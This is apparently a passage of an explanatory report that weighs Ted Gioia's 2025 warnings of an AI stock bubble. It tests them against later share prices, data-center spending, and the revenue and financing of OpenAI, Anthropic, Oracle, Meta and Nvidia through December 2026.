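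Even so, companies in general are not cutting back. Gartner's *AI Adoption in Software Market* reports that 77% of software buyers were raising their budgets in 2026, and 42% gave new AI functions as the main reason. Gartner sells advice to software companies and their customers, so it benefits from interest in AI. Budgets also reflect buyers' hopes rather than their actual gains.

### Has growth stalled at OpenAI?

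OpenAI's annualized revenue was $50 billion at the end of November 2026, about the same as two months earlier and roughly 20% below the company's target, Landymore reports. Annualized revenue is usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, but OpenAI instead combines subscription income with a projection based on recent use.

Huxiu says OpenAI had expected to reach $70 billion or more by the end of the year, after the popular GPT-6 helped raise third-quarter revenue by nearly half. But its next model, GPT-6.2, got a poor reception in November, and spending by individuals and businesses grew less than the company planned. OpenAI now expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, 80% more than it forecast at the start of the year.

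Demand for AI as a whole has not necessarily stalled, since OpenAI may be losing sales to Anthropic and Google. But Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth has slowed too, from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. No company could sustain even 47% for long, because its revenue would grow almost fivefold in a year.

OpenAI told the *Wall Street Journal* that its advertising business was growing rapidly and that it saw new opportunities in cybersecurity. Advertising would let it earn money from the roughly nine in ten users who do not pay. Huxiu puts annualized advertising revenue at $3 billion, up from $2 billion, but that is still only about 6% of OpenAI's total revenue.

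## Is the AI build-out a bubble, and has it burst?

The large fall in AI shares in the autumn of 2026 is not yet a burst, because by early December it had lasted only about two months and Meta was still spending almost twice as much on data centers and equipment as the year before. Ted Gioia announced a burst in October 2025, about a year before the market peaked. He was right about Oracle, whose share price has fallen about 70% since September 2025, and right that AI companies would need other people's money to finish the build-out.

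### The argument of August 2025

Gioia sent "Is This What a Bubble Looks Like at the Top?" to his paying subscribers in early August 2025. He opened with a *Wall Street Journal* story about Mark Zuckerberg trying to hire OpenAI's chief researcher, Mark Chen. Zuckerberg asked whether it would take a couple of hundred million dollars, or a billion. Meta had also paid $14 billion for a stake in Scale AI, a data-labeling company, to get its 28-year-old founder. Scale AI was losing money and had just laid off 14% of its staff.

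He contrasted these sums with what was happening to ordinary businesses. McDonald's said that many of its customers could no longer afford breakfast, Starbucks was closing 100 stores, and credit card debt was back at its record. On a single day, a friend of his received offers of two-dollar pizzas from both Pizza Hut and Papa John's. Gioia asked which of these two economies was real, and then made five claims about the boom:

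1. Five stocks were responsible for half of the stock market's gains.
2. The companies behind those stocks were betting everything on data centers. The build-out was contributing more to economic growth than all consumer spending, and it depended on four chief executives, "motivated perhaps by ego and rivalry".
3. Consumers showed no sign of being willing to pay for it.
4. Nobody could afford it. The bank Morgan Stanley put the cost at almost $3 trillion over three years, and the AI companies would have cash for only half.
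5. The electricity grid could not support the growth, and data centers used too much energy and water.

### Which of these claims are evidence of a bubble?

The best evidence of a bubble compares what investors are paying with what companies are likely to earn. Gioia came closest to this in his second claim, when he added that investors expected spending to keep growing at its latest rate. If share prices depended on growth that could not continue, they were too high, but he gave no figures for how much growth they depended on. Meta, one of his main examples, does not look very expensive by this test. 24/7 Wall St.'s *What To Expect Out of Meta By The End of 2026* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Meta's shares cost about 18 times the profit analysts expected for the following year.

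The third claim is also about earnings, and customers have since spent far more on AI than he expected. The comparison with consumer spending is about growth. Consumer spending is much larger than spending on data centers, but it was growing slowly, so the build-out could add more to growth in a particular quarter. This is a good reason to worry about what would happen to the economy if the build-out stopped, but it doesn't show whether the data centers will pay for themselves.

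The narrow market is consistent with a bubble but isn't strong evidence of one, because a few stocks can also lead the market when their companies' profits are growing fastest. Carvao (2025) gave a similar warning in *Is The AI Bubble Bursting?*, about two weeks after Gioia's post. Seven technology companies made up more than a third of the S&P 500, compared with 15% for five leading technology companies at the peak in 2000. Carvao thought this concentration raised the risk, but advised as much caution about predicting an imminent burst as about believing the hype.

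Morgan Stanley's estimate shows that the build-out depended on lenders and shareholders, who could lose confidence suddenly. But companies often borrow for investments that turn out well, so a gap between spending and cash doesn't prove the spending is a mistake.

The rest of the post is weaker. Huge pay offers are common in bubbles, but Meta was profitable enough to afford some extravagance. The restaurants might have struggled even without an AI boom. Water use and pollution do real harm, but they don't make shares overpriced unless the companies have to pay for the damage. An electricity shortage matters more because a data center without power earns nothing, but the shortage also limits how much companies can overbuild.

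### Is this like the dot-com bubble?

Gioia compared AI with the dot-com bubble only briefly. He wrote that imitation and groupthink drove the technology industry, and asked, "Has everybody forgotten the dotcom bubble?" In the late 1990s, investors paid very high prices for internet companies, and telephone companies borrowed heavily to lay far more cable than their customers needed. The Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002 and did not pass its old peak until 2015.

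A technology can succeed even if most of the people who invested in it at the peak lose money. People kept going online throughout the dot-com crash, for example, so ChatGPT's growth does not refute Gioia's claim that AI shares were too expensive.

The comparison with the dot-com bubble fails in one important way, because many dot-com companies had little revenue and no profit, whereas several of the largest buyers of AI equipment are among the most profitable companies in the world. Ehsan (2026) notes in *Oracle Stock Is Now Down Almost 70% From its Peak* that Microsoft pays for its AI capital expenditure with the cash its business generates. If AI fell short of these companies' expectations, they would lose a great deal of money, but most would survive.

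The claim holds up better for companies that borrow. By November 2026 Meta had $83.7 billion of debt and $82.4 billion of cash, according to 24/7 Wall St. Oracle is in a worse position. It rents out data centers and has a much smaller business than Meta to support its spending. Ehsan reports that Oracle's interest costs rose 55% in a year, to $1.4 billion a quarter.

Suppliers are also investing in their customers, as they did in the 1990s, when the equipment maker Lucent lent money to telephone companies that used it to buy Lucent's products. Google and Amazon own stakes in Anthropic, which rents computing from both. When Anthropic's value rises, they can report the increase as profit without selling any shares. Fortune reported in April 2026 that these gains had been the biggest source of profit growth at both companies in the previous quarter. The same money can therefore support Anthropic's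 spending and its suppliers' revenue and profits, all of which would suffer if Anthropic stopped growing.

In August 2026 an economist made this objection more sharply than Gioia had, warning that "profits are currently being funded by investors rather than earned from customers", as quoted in a headline on Fortune's *Tech Bubble* page. The warning applies well to OpenAI, which was spending more than twice its revenue, but much less well to Anthropic, which nearly covered its costs.

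### When did Gioia expect it to burst?

Gioia was careful about timing in the August post. He asked, "How much longer can it last?" and answered, "Maybe a few weeks or a few months or a few quarters." This is hard to test because he didn't say how many quarters he meant by "a few". The market peaked in October 2026, fourteen months later, or between four and five quarters. A generous reader could count that as a success, but share prices fall at some point in most periods of that length, so a forecast this loose deserves only a little credit even when it comes true.

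He was more definite and less accurate when he unlocked the post on 2 September 2025, writing that the month had been very turbulent and the stock market was "down sharply". The S&P 500 fell 0.7% that day, to 6,415.54, according to MarketBeat's *How major US stock indexes fared Tuesday, 9/2/2025* (2025). This was only its second daily fall since a record high, as Associated Press' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday, 9/3/2025* (2025) shows, and left it about 1.3% below that high. A week later, WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Tuesday, 9/9/2025* (2025) reported new records for the S&P 500, the Nasdaq and the Dow.

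Gioia also listed falls in individual shares, but gave them in "points", meaning dollars of share price. The same number of points is a much larger percentage fall for a cheap share than for an expensive one.

| Company | Fall in points | Approximate share price before the fall | Approximate fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 15 | $180 | 8% |
| Microsoft | 20 | $525 | 4% |
| Meta | 30 | $765 | 4% |

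Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, fell about twice as far as Meta in percentage terms, though Meta's fall was the largest in points. Gioia was right that these companies had done worse than the rest of the market. But falls of this size are ordinary for technology shares, and MarketBeat blamed that day's losses mainly on rising interest rates in the bond market. When bonds pay more, investors are less willing to pay high prices for shares.

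### Did the bubble burst in October 2025?

In *The Bubble Just Burst*, published on 30 October 2025, Gioia (2025) stopped hedging and called the falls in Meta's and Oracle's shares "the sound of a bubble popping." He wrote that Meta's shares had dropped by more than $80, wiping out $200 billion, after it announced a great quarter and more spending on AI. Oracle's shares had risen 36% in one day in September after it announced a huge contract with OpenAI, but had since fallen $60.

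Meta's and Oracle's shares did both fall. CommBank's *Wall Street indexes fall as tech majors drag* (2025) reports that Meta fell 11.3%, its worst day in three years, after forecasting "notably larger" capital expenditure for 2026. Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2025) also mentions a $15.9 billion tax charge, which reduced Meta's reported profit but required no cash payment at the time. Oracle's $60 fall was about 18% of its record close of $328. It erased about two-thirds of the one-day jump, so investors still valued Oracle more highly than they had before the contract.

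Gioia asked why investors did not like AI, but they seem to have been distinguishing between companies that could show revenue from their data centers and companies that could not, rather than giving up on AI. Alphabet, Google's parent company, was also spending heavily on data centers, and WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday, 10/30/2025* (2025) reports that its shares climbed the same day. Sherwood News' *Big Tech sends stocks lower* attributes the rise to better results than investors expected, helped by strong growth in Google's cloud business, which rents computing to other companies. Meta has no comparable business.

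The broader market fell only slightly. The Nasdaq closed at about 23,581, down 1.6% from the record it had set the day before, and then rose 17% over the next year. If a bubble has burst only when prices fall far and stay down, Gioia's headline was wrong.

### Who paid for the build-out?

Companies went on to spend much more. Meta expects its capital expenditure to roughly double in 2026. Ehsan reports that Oracle spent $28.5 billion in one recent quarter, $5.4 billion more than the cash its business generated.

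Gioia had written that it was "not clear where that money will be found". Oracle raised much of it from investors. It sold $20 billion of new shares, and in November 2026 raised roughly $20 billion more, half from shares and half from debt. It also arranged vendor financing, in which suppliers help fund a customer's purchases. Oracle then announced that it had all the money it needed to fulfill its OpenAI contract. So the claim that nobody could afford the build-out has been wrong so far, but Gioia was right that the cash would have to come from somewhere else.

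Lenders have become more nervous. 中金在线's *甲骨文大跌超8%，创近3年新低* (2026) reports that on 4 December the annual cost of insuring Oracle's debt against default for five years reached a record 3.85% of the amount insured.

They have good reason to be nervous. Oracle values its five-year OpenAI contract at $300 billion, an average of $60 billion a year. OpenAI's annualized revenue at the end of November was $50 billion, less than that average, and it was losing money. The payments may start small and grow, but Oracle also has to build the data centers and find power for them on time, so Gioia's point about electricity could still matter.

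### The Anthropic share sale

Anthropic raised the largest sum. On 19 November 2026 it sold 980 million shares to the public at $83 each, for about $81 billion. The Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reports that the shares rose 17% on the first day, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion. That is about 26 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, a price that makes sense only if Anthropic keeps growing quickly for years.

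In its filing before the sale, Anthropic also disclosed about $895 billion of future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Nolan. The share sale covers about 9% of that. The commitments are contracts for future purchases, not debt in the usual sense, but Anthropic will probably still owe much of the money if its customers leave. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would need 13 years of revenue to cover the full amount, with nothing left for staff or other costs.

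The sale went ahead during a steep fall in other AI shares, which is some evidence against the view that the bubble had already burst. In 2001 and 2002, by contrast, investors had little appetite for new internet companies at any price. Anthropic's shares dropped below $83 within a week, but were about 45% above that price by 4 December, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). But large share sales are common near the top of a boom, when owners can get the best price, so the sale's success is evidence of what investors believed but doesn't show that they were right.

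### The sell-off of autumn 2026

The table compares share prices shortly after Gioia announced the burst with prices a year later.

| | Autumn 2025 | High in 2026 | Latest | Change since autumn 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq Composite | 23,581 (30 October) | about 27,600 (October) | 24,187 (4 December) | +3% |
| Meta | $666 (30 October) | at least $719 (October) | $641 (11 November) | −4% |
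| Oracle | about $268 (30 October) | about $250 | about $97 (4 December) | −64% |
| Nvidia | $187 (17 November) | $239 (6 October) | about $139 (early December) | −26% |

Some of these figures are estimates. The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026) put the Nasdaq at 24,315 on 5 November, about 12% below its record, which implies a peak of around 27,600. Oracle's 2025 price comes from Gioia's figure of a $60 fall, and its high is for the year to 20 November 2026. Oracle's latest price combines reports from 第一财经's *甲骨文跌超8%* (2026) and Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops 586 Points as OpenAI Sinks Tech Stocks*. The Nvidia prices come from Dow Jones' *Nvidia on Track for Lowest Close Since July 2025* (2026), except the December price, which comes from *Nvidia-Aktie 43% unter Allzeithoch*.

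Someone who sold a Nasdaq fund on the day of Gioia's post would have missed both the 17% rise and the fall that followed. With a year's interest on the cash, they would probably have done about as well as someone who held on. Someone who sold Oracle shares that day would have done much better than someone who kept them.

Oracle is the best case for Gioia. Its share price has had a large fall lasting over a year, though its spending has not fallen. Nvidia is harder to interpret. Its quarterly revenue more than doubled in a year to $115.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Ends at $145.98 as Shares Hit a Fresh 52-Week Low* (2026). MarketWatch's *Nvidia's stock clinches a stretch of weekly losses not seen since 2008* (2026) attributes much of the fall in Nvidia's share price to the company's own troubles, including a board investigation and the resignation of its chief executive, Jensen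 Huang, who has since returned. Investors also expected higher interest rates, which tend to push all share prices down.

But doubts about AI's earnings were a major cause too. On 4 December the Nasdaq fell 2.4% after the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's revenue had stalled. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, fell 12%. According to the Associated Press's *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain for the week* (2026), the main worry is whether AI can produce enough profit and productivity to justify the chips and data centers. Gioia had been asking almost the same question for over a year.

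Gioia also expected a burst to "take down a lot of others". That had not happened by early December. The Associated Press reports that more stocks in the S&P 500 rose than fell on 4 December, even though the index lost 1.5%. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) puts the index at 7,297, which was still 7% higher than on the day he said the bubble had burst.

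Luke Lango, a technology analyst who edits an investment newsletter, called OpenAI's figures arguably the worst news since the sell-off began, because the case for AI shares depends on exponential demand. But he told Kiplinger that customers were probably switching AI companies rather than abandoning AI, since Anthropic was still growing well. Anthropic's shares rose 4.1% that day. Lango's explanation seems the better reading of the revenue figures, but it helps Oracle little, because Oracle needs OpenAI in particular to pay.

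A fall of 12% over two months is too small and too recent to count as a burst. The Nasdaq also dropped 7% in June 2026, according to a Fortune headline, and then recovered to set its October record. Cuts in capital expenditure would be a more serious sign. Meta has not yet announced its 2027 budget and plans to say more when it reports its fourth-quarter results.
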